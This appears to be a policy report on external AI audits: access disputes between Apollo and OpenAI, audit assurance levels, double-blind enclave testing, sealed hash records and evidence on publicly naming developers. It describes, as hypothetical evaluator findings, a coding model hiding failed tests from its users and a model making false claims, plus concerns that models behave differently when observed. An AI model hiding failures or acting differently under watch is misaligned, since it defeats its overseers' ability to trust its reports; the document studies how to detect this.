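Within three weeks of the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training" (English wording from Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). That part is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Outside experts told TechCrunch that Apollo couldn't credibly judge from so little whether OpenAI's systems act as their creators intend.

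Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. He added that he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Chen said the evaluators have access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, the transcripts and the monitoring systems, as well as contact with staff. He said Apollo could ask for more.

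Chen and Meinke may be describing the same access. OpenAI's November announcement divided Apollo's work into two stages. For the first, it promised selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant data and flagged behaviour. The same announcement offered METR a single large reinforcement learning run. If Apollo has only that run for now and will get the rest later, Chen's word "initial" is accurate and Meinke's complaint was premature. If OpenAI regards that run as the whole assignment, Meinke is right, and OpenAI has cut back what it announced.

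The difference decides which of Apollo's four questions it can answer:

| Apollo's question | What one reinforcement learning run can show |
|---|---|
| Does training reward subversion? | An answer for this run, but not for other phases of training or other models |
| Can tests provoke it? | A partial answer, if Apollo can run its own tests on versions saved during the run |
| Does it happen when OpenAI's staff use the models? | Almost nothing, because this needs records of that use |
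| Would the model's reasoning reveal it? | A partial answer, because models may reason differently outside training |

Nightingale was more critical in a memo on the terms, writing that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and not enough for what Apollo has to check. Its researchers expect that Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion, though OpenAI could still prevent this by granting more access in the remaining months.

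### What the right to explain limits achieved

Apollo's right to describe its conditions probably made Meinke's post possible. Under OpenAI's 2025 wording for suppliers, he would have needed the company's consent to publish it. The public also learned of the problem near the start of a four-month project, when OpenAI could still fix it, rather than from the final report. Chen's answer put a description of the access on record, and readers can later compare it with what Apollo reports.

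But the right did not get Apollo more access, at least in the days after the post, or settle who was correct. Neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused, and OpenAI didn't specify which part of Meinke's statement it considered wrong, according to Infobae. Readers therefore know roughly what the disagreement is about, but not what Apollo asked for.

A public record of requests, like the one Transluce has promised, would have helped here. If Apollo had written that it asked for records of internal use on a certain date and OpenAI declined, Chen would have had to dispute this or defend the decision. Such a record could give the type of data, the date, the answer and the reason without revealing confidential details. It would also make an evaluator look less like a negotiator airing a grievance, which was more or less Chen's accusation.

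Even full disclosure of limits can't replace missing evidence. If Nightingale is right and Apollo's report is inconclusive, OpenAI will still be able to mention that six outside researchers spent four months in its offices, and some people will find that reassuring. Apollo can make this less likely by putting the unanswered questions next to the findings in the summary, where a journalist or legislator with ten minutes will see them.

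### A model statement of limits

The following statement is for another invented assessment, in which Northgate checks whether a coding model hides failed software tests from the people it works for. The contract doesn't allow Northgate to name the developer.

> **Limits of this assessment.** We assessed one coding model in the third quarter of 2026, while it was on sale, and our results don't apply to later versions. The developer does not permit us to name it. Three of our staff worked on site for ten days, though we had asked for twenty. We asked for transcripts of the model's work for customers and for the developer's own staff. The developer refused the customer transcripts, citing privacy, so we can't say how often the model hides failed tests from customers. We drew 1,200 staff transcripts at random from about 90,000. Software flagged 140 of them, and we read all 140 and confirmed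 36 cases of the model hiding failed tests. We also read 200 of the 1,060 unflagged transcripts and found no cases. The software could still have missed up to about 14, so the true number in our sample is probably between 36 and 50. The developer removed two passages from this report. One described its monitoring software, and its removal affects none of our conclusions. The other gave the number of alerts that the monitoring software raised. Without that number, readers can't check our conclusion that the software missed most cases, and we don't think this redaction was necessary. An employee told us something about the monitoring software that the developer declined to confirm. We couldn't establish it ourselves, so we draw no conclusion about how the software worked before July. We ran two other tests on this model, but our contract bars us from publishing the results. The developer paid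 us a fixed fee, agreed before testing, and gave us free use of the model. We do no other business with it. The developer read a draft, and we corrected two dates at its request but changed no figures or conclusions. It considers our definition of "hiding" too broad, and we print its comments in full in the appendix.

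## Ways to confirm a confidential result without publishing it

Northgate states its limits candidly, but readers still have to take its word that 36 of the 1,200 transcripts show the model hiding failed tests. If the contract keeps the transcripts and the developer's name secret, the public can't check this, but someone else may be able to. Northgate can at least make it impossible to change its account later.

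### A full report for a few readers and a summary for the rest

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that outside auditors issue two versions of a report. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full text, and the public would get a summary or a redacted copy. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, runs the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). His co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so some of the people who might carry out these audits helped write the proposal.

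The full version matters because somebody can compare it with the summary. Suppose Northgate's full report gives 36 in 1,200 and its summary mentions only "rare lapses". A regulator who had read both could object. A company director has less reason to, since the softer wording suits the company. Transluce's unredacted findings on OpenAI go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That is better than nobody seeing them, but readers should ask whether anyone outside the company also gets the full text.

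The public can't see the evidence, so the summary has to explain how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this. They attach "very high uncertainty" to their cost estimates.

| Level | What the auditor does | What it should catch | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Tests one system for a few weeks or months, and relies heavily on the company's own statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Gaps between documents and practice, and anything the company hides on purpose | $300,000–$600,000 |
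| AAL-2 | Spends months on internal documents, logs and staff interviews, and repeats some of the company's tests | Sloppy practice and cherry-picked results | Problems in areas it did not sample, and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Monitors the company for years, with full access to all its models | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
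| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, with hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately, and they counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first examples. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it. Northgate's ten days on site would reach AAL-1 at most.

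A summary can be accurate and still mislead if the auditor examined the wrong system. A company runs many versions of its models, and the one it sells may have tighter controls than a version its own staff use. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness". To guard against it, the summary should list the systems the auditor did not examine. They also want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds, so that it lapses when, for example, the company gives the model a new tool.

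Readers of a summary have to trust the auditor. The proposed safeguards for the auditor's independence become stricter at higher levels. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms that stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Staff would have to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. At AAL-2, an auditor could not depend too heavily on one source of income. At AAL-3, the money could not come from the audited company, and an oversight body would receive the unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself.

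Brundage and colleagues also want governments to set up a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Without such a body, a false summary is exposed only if someone with the full version speaks up, and most of those people may work for the developer.

### A second evaluator

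Northgate could ask another evaluator to check its work and say publicly whether it agrees. What the second evaluator needs depends on which part of the finding it checks.

The second evaluator could check Northgate's reading of the transcripts with only the transcripts and Northgate's definition of "hiding". It could reread the 36 confirmed cases and the 104 that the software flagged but Northgate rejected. It could also read some of the 860 transcripts that no person has opened. If it read another 400 unflagged transcripts and found no hiding, the upper limit on missed cases would fall from about 14 to about 3.

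Repeating the test takes access to the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three access levels (ALs):

- **AL1:** The evaluator sends requests and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. It gets little background information.
- **AL2:** The evaluator also sees some of the model's workings, such as the probability that the model gives to each possible next word. It gets substantial information about how the developer built, tested and protected the model.
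- **AL3:** The evaluator can inspect all of the model's workings and retrain it for a test. It gets comprehensive information.

These levels describe what an evaluator may see, while the assurance levels describe how sure it can be of its conclusion. AL1 would be enough to rerun Northgate's test. A second evaluator that suspected that the model behaves better when observed would want AL2 or AL3.

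A second evaluator would also need time and the right version of the model. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the British AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The developer may have replaced the model by the time the second evaluator starts, so the developer has to keep the old version running until the check is finished.

A second evaluator with the same access is limited to the same evidence. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point out that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack could answer only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the agreed scope also left out how the behaviour arose during training. Another team on the same terms might have found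 mistakes in the first team's interpretation, but it would have learned no more about the training.

The second evaluator may not need identical access, however. Goyal and colleagues tested how far one resource can replace another. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how much of a model's workings each could see, how many questions it could ask and how much computing power it had. They gave the networks three tasks:

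- Estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models for this. More questions and more computing power helped more than a view of the model's workings.
- Detecting lies by four large language models. Seeing one internal layer of the model was the important step, and extra questions and computing power helped modestly.
- Detecting a cheating developer that passes off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another. Here a view of the model's workings was decisive.

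If a developer refuses to open up the model, a second evaluator might still confirm a finding about bias by asking the model more questions. But the evaluator would struggle to rule out that the developer was feeding it false answers, which is a suspicious reader's main concern. The cheating experiment used small models built for the purpose, so its result may not carry over to frontier models.

Agreement between two evaluators is weaker evidence if they share staff, funders or software. Because the field is small, Northgate should look outside its own circle for a second evaluator, and it should not let the developer choose. Repeating the whole evaluation could also cost about as much as the original work, and it gives more outsiders access to secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest protecting those secrets with safeguards already used in other industries, such as temporary accounts and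 document rooms on the company's premises, though these take up the developer's staff time.

### Why evaluators need privacy too

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators need protection just as much as developers do, and that existing methods mostly neglect evaluators. Much of the debate about access also focuses on protecting the developer.

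They define the problem with sets. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. If these sets overlap (P_M ∩ R_E is not empty), there is a privacy problem. Similarly, P_E is the information that the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_M the information that the owner requires from the evaluator. If P_E and R_M also overlap, the problem is mutual, and one side can't solve it by disclosing its own information.

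The owner's private information usually includes the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone could use to run a copy of the model. The evaluator's private information includes its test questions, which it has to keep out of training data. Questions about weapons or cyberattacks can also be dangerous in themselves. The scoring method may need protection too, since a developer that knows how an evaluator measures safety can build a model to do well on that measure. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that without privacy for the evaluator, it is hard to trust its independence or its results.

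Keeping the questions secret prevents the developer from pointing out faulty ones. A developer with a bad score therefore has to trust the evaluator's judgement, much as readers do.

### The double-blind test of Gemini

In summer 2026, AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested a Google model without showing Google the questions or seeing the model's weights. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how they did it.

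The tests ran in a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer where the chip encrypts everything in memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip also computes a hash of the software in the enclave. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes completely if one letter of the file changes. The chip signs the hash with a key derived from secrets built in at the factory. Both sides can then confirm which software will handle their data before they send any.

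The procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares its questions and its own code.
2. One of them starts the enclave, usually on a rented cloud machine, and pays for it. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Each side asks the enclave for the signed hash and checks it.
4. If necessary, the two sides exchange mock versions of the model and the test, so that each can write code that fits the other's.
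5. Each side uploads its real material. It may black out parts of its code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each side reads the other's code and decides whether to approve it. For the blacked-out parts, a program confirms that they use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever side they agreed on.

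*PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that used software from OpenMined, a nonprofit that has worked on such tools since 2017. AVERI took questions about weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry group MLCommons. The Singapore institute wrote its own questions to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

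| | Google | AVERI | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Yes | No | No |
| The test questions | No | Yes | No |
| The model's answers | No | Yes | No |
| The results | In a confidential report | Yes | No |

AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers themselves. MINT Research reports that AVERI then gave Google written findings and some small-scale figures. Readers know who took part and which model they tested, but MINT Research reports that no safety score for the model became public. "Double-blind" here means only that the developer and the evaluator could not see each other's secrets.

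The pilot showed that two organisations will trust an enclave with material they want to protect. In an earlier trial, described in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), Anthropic and the British institute ran the old model GPT-2 on biology questions. That trial did not show the same trust, because both the model and the questions were already public, but it did produce certificates showing that only code approved by both sides had run.

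*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls the Google model "frontier class". That is generous, because Google had presented it as the fastest and cheapest of its 2.5 family, it had been on general sale for a year, and it fitted on a single graphics chip. The largest models need many machines working together, and Trask and colleagues name this as the next thing to attempt.

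The bigger weakness is how much the evaluators still had to trust Google. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't work together against them, but in this pilot the cloud provider was also the developer under test. Google's own services signed and checked the proof of what was running. Outsiders could not check that the enclave's operating system matched its published code by rebuilding it. Google's model also relied on some proprietary code that would have been too much work to replace, and nobody could inspect that code or restrict it to the agreed list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Trask and colleagues disclose all of these gaps, although half of the report's 30 authors list Google as an employer or affiliation.

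The hash identifies the software in the enclave, but an evaluator that can't see the weights also needs a way to tell whether they belong to the model customers use. A developer that wanted a good result could upload a more cautious version. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors at AAL-2 compare statistical patterns in the outputs of the tested model and the one on sale. AVERI could have done a simple version of this check by sending both models ordinary questions that it didn't mind revealing.

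Encryption adds less than 5% to the computing work, according to measurements by the chip maker Nvidia that Trask and colleagues cite. The larger burden was the time people spent on legal agreements and on reading each other's code. AVERI took no payment for its work, though it accepts free model access from Google DeepMind and other developers.

An enclave would make sense for a secret test that Northgate wants to repeat on several developers' models. It would help little with the transcripts of staff at work, where the hard part is judging what the model did.

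### A sealed record

A hash can also protect a finding without an enclave, and it takes almost no resources. The following example is an illustration, not an established practice among AI evaluators.

Northgate writes a file containing the developer's name, the model's version and the full report. It calculates the file's hash and prints the hash in its anonymous report. Two years later, when the contract allows, it publishes the file. Anyone can then calculate the file's hash and compare it with the printed one. If Northgate has changed the developer, the version or a single figure, the two hashes will differ.

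The simplest form of this can reveal the developer's name. Nobody can work backwards from a hash to the file, but anyone can guess what the file contains and check whether the hash matches. If Northgate sealed only the developer's name, and eight companies could have built the model, a reader could find the right one by hashing all eight names. Adding the version number helps very little, because 20 known versions per company would make only 160 combinations, which a laptop can try in an instant. Adding the report doesn't help either if readers already have its text.

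Northgate therefore has to add a long random number, which it keeps secret until it opens the record. A reader who guesses the developer's name then cannot confirm it without also guessing the number. A number made of 128 random bits, equivalent to 128 coin tosses, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A computer making a trillion guesses a second would need roughly 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

Northgate should publish the hash somewhere it can't quietly edit, such as a newspaper or several independent archives. It should also leave a copy of the file and the random value with a lawyer, since nobody can open the record without them. Before signing the contract, it should get the developer's permission to open the record on a certain date or after a certain event, because the hash is useless if Northgate may never open the record.

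A developer's internal label for a model version might reveal something about how it built the model. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version an arbitrary identifier instead. If developers did this, Northgate could seal the identifier, and readers could later check whether it belonged to the version on sale.

An opened seal proves that Northgate had written exactly this report by the date it published the hash, but not that the report is true, because Northgate could have invented all 36 cases before sealing it. If the developer signed the file before Northgate sealed it, readers would learn that the developer agreed on which model Northgate had tested, but they would still have to trust Northgate about what it found.

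The seal also doesn't prove that there was only one file. Northgate could write eight versions of its report, each naming a different developer, seal them all, and later open whichever was most useful. It could also disclose results selectively by sealing honest reports on six models and opening only the most alarming one.

### A register of engagements

A public register, also hypothetical here, would address this. Evaluators would enter every assessment when they sign the contract, before they know the result. Medical researchers register clinical trials for the same reason. Each entry would give a number, the quarter and the kind of test, but not the developer. When the work ended, the evaluator would add one hash and mark the report as published, withheld or abandoned. Northgate could no longer seal eight versions of one report, because each entry would have room for only one hash.

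Suppose the register shows that Northgate began 14 assessments in a year and published nine reports. Readers know what kind of tests the other five were, but not what they found. If four of the five tested whether models deceive their users, readers might treat Northgate's reassuring published report on deception with some caution.

Cryptography cannot stop an evaluator from leaving an assessment off the register. Someone with the right to inspect Northgate's books could find the omission by checking for invoices for paid work and contracts for unpaid work. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose would be well placed to make these checks and run the register. It would have to be careful with small evaluators, because if everyone knows that a firm has only one client, even an entry that omits the developer's name reveals whose model the firm tested.

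## Whether naming a developer changes what it does

A sealed record or a second evaluator can make an anonymous result more believable, but neither puts much pressure on the developer. Supporters of naming argue that a company fixes a problem sooner when its customers and rivals know the problem is its own. This is hard to test on frontier AI developers because there are so few. The closest evidence comes from face-analysis software and Wisconsin hospitals, and the best case for leaving names out comes from aviation.

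### Gender Shades and the retest

In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. The programs came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sold its program as Face++. The 1,270 test photographs showed members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and included far more women and darker-skinned people than the usual collections. Their paper, *Gender Shades* (2018), reported that the programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

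In December 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru sent all three companies a draft that left out the company names, along with the planned publication date. The version with the names came out in February 2018, with coverage in *The New York Times*.

In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same test on the three companies' then-current products and on those of Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not covered (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The table shows the error rates for darker-skinned women.

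| Company | Named in *Gender Shades* | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies had released new versions and did better than the two newcomers. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, so the audit very probably influenced them.

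It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the naming. The first audit did not test Amazon or Kairos at all, so comparing them with the first three companies can't separate the effect of being named from the effect of being tested. Without a 2017 figure for either company, the comparison also can't show whether they had improved over the same 15 months. In addition, Buolamwini and Gebru picked the first three companies partly for their market position rather than at random, while Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon because police forces were using its software.

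IBM had results from an improved version of its system ready for Buolamwini to present alongside the study in February 2018. It must have started work before the study publicly named it, when it had only a private warning and a publication date. The threat of being named may have been enough to prompt the improvement.

A named company also has a reason to make its fix look as good as possible. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only answers in which its program was more than 99% confident.

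### Companies fixed what the auditors had published

*Actionable Auditing* also named Amazon. In October 2019, Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested Amazon and Microsoft again for *Saving Face* (2020), along with Clarifai, which earlier audits had not covered. They used photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each combination of gender and lighter or darker skin, and tested several tasks besides guessing gender. For each task, they calculated the gap between each program's highest and lowest accuracy across the groups.

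| Company | Gap when guessing gender | Gap when guessing age |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 points | 29.5 points |
| Amazon | 0.5 points | 29.1 points |
| Clarifai | 19.1 points | 11.2 points |

Microsoft and Amazon had almost no gap left between groups on gender, the task in the published audits. Darker-skinned women still fared far worse than the best group on age, which the audits had not covered. Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may push companies to fix only the exact task that the auditors publish.

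The figures are consistent with that but don't prove it. Guessing someone's age to within eight years is harder than guessing gender, and no earlier measurement shows whether the age gap used to be even wider. Clarifai's smaller gap on age is not much of an achievement either, since it got only 55% of ages right overall. Four of the six researchers worked at Google, which was not among the companies tested.

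A developer named in an evaluation may train away one embarrassing behaviour and leave similar ones in place. If Northgate Testing named the developer of the model that made false claims in 11 of 60 office tasks, the developer could train out the false claims in those tasks within a month. Northgate would need to retest with new tasks, some of them outside office work, before it could say that the model had become more honest.

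### Public and private reports on Wisconsin hospitals

The Wisconsin study comes closer to a real test of naming, because it includes organisations that received their results in private. In 2001 the Alliance, a group of employers around Madison that buys health care together, published *QualityCounts*, a report on 24 hospitals. It named and ranked the hospitals, and rated each as better than expected, as expected or worse than expected on deaths and complications. Newspapers carried the report, and employers sent it to their staff's homes.

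Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, used the state's other 98 general hospitals for comparison, randomly assigning each to receive either a private report on its own performance or no report. Seven hospitals dropped out for lack of data, leaving 115 across the three groups. About nine months after the public report came out, the researchers asked managers in all three groups what they were doing to improve. *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005) describes the hospitals' results two years after the public report.

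| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement activities in obstetrics, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Improvement activities in cardiac care, out of 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Low scorers in obstetrics that were working to reduce bleeding after birth | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Low scorers in obstetrics still "worse than expected" two years later | 1 of 8 | Two-thirds of 15 | Almost two-thirds of 12 |

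The row on bleeding is the most striking. Hospitals with private reports knew as much about their own poor scores as the named hospitals did, and most of them saw bleeding as a major cause, yet they were far less likely to be working on it. Hospitals mostly did not act on a known weakness unless the public knew about it too.

The results for patients are less clear than they look in that row. Some low scorers improve by luck in any group, so the comparison between groups matters, but the public group had only eight low scorers. When Hibbard and colleagues adjusted for hospital size and chance variation in the scores, the public and private groups both improved more than the group with no report, and by about the same amount. An advantage for public reports reappeared only when the researchers left out one large regional hospital, the only named one whose rating had fallen. They are open about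 this, but it is a weak basis for preferring public reports, because leaving out the only case that got worse will nearly always improve a group's result.

The 24 named hospitals were also all in the Alliance's own region, where employers had already been pressing for better care, so they may have been more ready to respond than hospitals elsewhere. The hospitals reported their own activities in the survey, and managers at named hospitals were more likely to answer it. The private reports also gave less information about how other hospitals had done, so part of the apparent effect of publicity could have come from seeing that a nearby hospital does better. An evaluator can give a developer this kind of comparison without naming anyone in public, by telling it privately that its model came fourth out of five.

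Naming also made the hospitals angry. On a scale from 1 to 5, managers at named hospitals rated the validity of the data 2.1 on average, compared with 2.6 at hospitals with private reports. Among the named hospitals, those with the lowest scores were the most dismissive of the data, but they also started more improvement work than any others. A developer that attacks a report in public may therefore still be fixing the problem behind it.

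The named hospitals seem to have acted to protect their reputation, and patients' choices had little to do with it. Hibbard and colleagues examined 2,234 hospital stays and found no movement of patients towards the better hospitals or away from the worse ones. Two years on, only 10% of people who had seen the report had used it to choose or recommend a hospital, though almost half had talked about it. People who had seen it were also better at identifying the good and bad hospitals. The named hospitals had expected the report to affect their image but not their share of patients, and they were right.

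Publishing measures can also draw effort away from other work. A later Wisconsin scheme reported on groups of doctors. According to the Commonwealth Fund, the groups improved on many measures, including breast cancer screening, but had to choose which ones to act on. Raji and colleagues found the same narrowness in face analysis.

### Confidential reports in aviation

Aviation has the longest experience of learning from reports without names. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same kind of approach instruction and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

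The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then opened a confidential reporting scheme. Pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which cannot punish them, has therefore run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976, with FAA funding.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send NASA accounts of errors and near misses. NASA's analysts may call them for details. The analysts then return the slip that identifies the reporter, remove the names of people and companies, and make dates and times less precise where they could identify someone. The edited report goes into a public database, and NASA reports urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can fix them.

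The FAA does not use these reports to punish the people who file them, unless the reports concern an accident or a crime. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it within ten days will also usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation from someone else. This second protection doesn't come from anonymity, and it is probably a large part of why people file reports.

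ASRS has received more than two million reports, most of them about events that no accident investigator would have seen. Its effect on safety is much harder to measure. Flying became far safer over the same decades, but airlines also gained better aircraft, training and collision warnings, and there was no aviation system without ASRS to compare with. The reports also don't show how often a problem occurs, because people choose what to report.

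ASRS is a weaker precedent for hiding an AI developer's name than it first appears. It protects the person reporting and the airline, but its public database keeps the make and model of the aircraft. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, journalists searched the database and found earlier complaints from pilots about that model. They could not have done so if NASA had replaced the model with "a modern airliner". The closest AI equivalent would be a scheme in which a developer's employees report failures anonymously, but readers can still see which model failed.

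### How AI developers and testers have responded

The evidence from AI consists of individual cases, with nothing as systematic as the Wisconsin study. The clearest change after a public, named criticism came from Chatbot Arena, which tightened its rules on private testing within months of the paper by Singh and colleagues. As in Wisconsin, it made the change even though it disputed the findings.

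Apollo's public dispute with OpenAI is less informative. It was about the terms of an assessment, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond to a safety failure publicly attributed to it.

Private warnings can also work. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had reported two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a tool that carries out tasks online for its user. An attacker could have combined them to take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day, before the public knew about them. These flaws were an easy case because nobody at the company would have wanted to keep them. A company is less likely to act as quickly when the fix would delay a launch or make a product less useful.

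OpenAI also chose to tell that story. Developers have no reason to publicise private warnings they ignored, so the known cases are likely to make private reporting look better than it is.

Anonymous public findings have the opposite problem, because outsiders can rarely tell when they lead to a fix. The unnamed developer whose biological safeguards the AI Security Institute got around in 10 minutes may have fixed them the same week, but outsiders cannot connect a later improvement to the finding without knowing whose system it was. The shortage of documented fixes after anonymous reports is therefore not good evidence that anonymity fails, though anonymity does mean that nobody can hold the developer to a promise.

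### When a name is worth publishing

If an evaluator wants other testers to learn about a kind of failure, the developer's name is the least useful part of the report. Testers need to know what the model was doing, which tools it had and how the evaluator noticed the failure. Anonymity may help if it persuades a developer to share a failure that only its own staff have seen. But the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) depends on having many reports, and a single unnamed incident is little more than an anecdote. AI evaluators would need a shared collection of reports in a standard format before they could find patterns, and it should keep the equivalent of the aircraft's model wherever possible.

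An evaluator that wants one developer to fix one problem has to give that developer everything it needs to reproduce the failure. The public doesn't need the developer's name at that stage. Naming the developer becomes useful if it does nothing, and it has to know in advance that publication is coming. Buolamwini and Gebru shared a private draft and then published a paper with names on a fixed date, which combines the benefits of private disclosure and public naming. An evaluator can do the same only if its contract lets it publish the name.

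Buyers need the developer's name and the exact model version from the start. The Wisconsin figures suggest that few would act on this information, but switching was unusually hard for patients there. Most doctors in the area worked with only one hospital, so changing hospitals often meant changing doctors. A company that uses a model over the internet can sometimes switch to a rival's within days, and large customers employ people to read reports. Naming developers could therefore move more business in AI than naming hospitals did in Wisconsin, though this is a guess, and a weaker one for companies that have built their products closely around one model.

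### A small market in which the developer controls access

The named hospitals could not stop the Alliance from rating them, because the data came from the state. *Gender Shades* used products that anyone could buy. The evidence in favour of naming therefore comes from cases in which the evaluator did not depend on access that the organisation being tested could withdraw.

If an evaluator of unreleased models names a developer and loses early access to its next model as a result, the public gains one correction and may lose several later findings. Neither study measured that loss, because it could not arise in the cases they examined. Their results apply best to tests of released models, where a developer can complain about a report but can't easily prevent the next one. For unreleased models, the evaluator's dependence on goodwill is closer to NASA's dependence on volunteers, except that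 NASA has many thousands of pilots who might report, while a single frontier developer that stops cooperating may deprive the field of a large share of its evidence.

An unnamed frontier developer is also easier to identify than an unnamed airline, because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

On the other hand, competition between a few firms might strengthen the effect of naming. Raji and Buolamwini argue that auditors should name several companies together, because once one of them improves, the others look worse. The face-analysis market they studied, with a handful of large suppliers, resembles the AI market more closely than the 24 non-profit hospitals do, but their study has a weaker comparison than the hospital study.

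Evaluators could produce better evidence by running a randomized trial. There are too few developers to randomize, but there are many findings. A group of evaluators could send each new finding about a released model to its developer, then randomly choose whether to name the developer publicly after 30 days or after 180. At the end of the fifth month, they would retest every model with fresh tasks and compare how many problems developers had fixed in each group. Developers would know in both cases that publication was coming, so the trial would measure the effect of publicity beyond that of the warning. The evaluators would exclude findings that attackers could use, and they would have to count how often a developer cut off an evaluator afterwards.

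## Rules and proposals on what audits must disclose

A developer that can end an evaluator's access can also use its contracts to decide whether a bad result appears under its name, unless a law prevents it. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to pass a law that will require large AI developers to hire outside auditors and publish their reports. Other governments have done less, and developers, evaluators and independent researchers disagree about how freely outsiders should be able to publish.

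### What developers want

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, describes how members use outside assessors to confirm the developer's own tests, test the model by other methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The developer decides when to bring assessors in and how deeply to involve them. Under the Forum's principles, the developer gives assessors "only the minimum information necessary", protects its training data and model weights, and holds the assessors to confidentiality agreements. The reasons are partly commercial and partly about safety, since a detailed account of a safeguard could help someone get around it.

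The Forum wants assessors to report their results in full and admit their limitations, but it doesn't specify who should receive the reports. It lists rules for sharing findings among the issues the field still has to resolve. Companies set their own rules for review before publication. OpenAI, for example, checks for confidentiality and accuracy.

Developers have good reason to check an evaluation for accuracy, because a team that has spent a few days with a system can easily misdescribe it. But they don't need power over the text to do this. They can send corrections, and the evaluator can print the ones it rejects. Confidentiality is harder to protect this way, because a secret can't be taken back after publication. Withholding secrets can also mean withholding evidence. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a person with knowledge of past dealings said that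 what developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk.

### The evaluators' open letter

Evaluators gave their own terms on September 18, 2026, within a week of Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges to let them in. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with five conditions:

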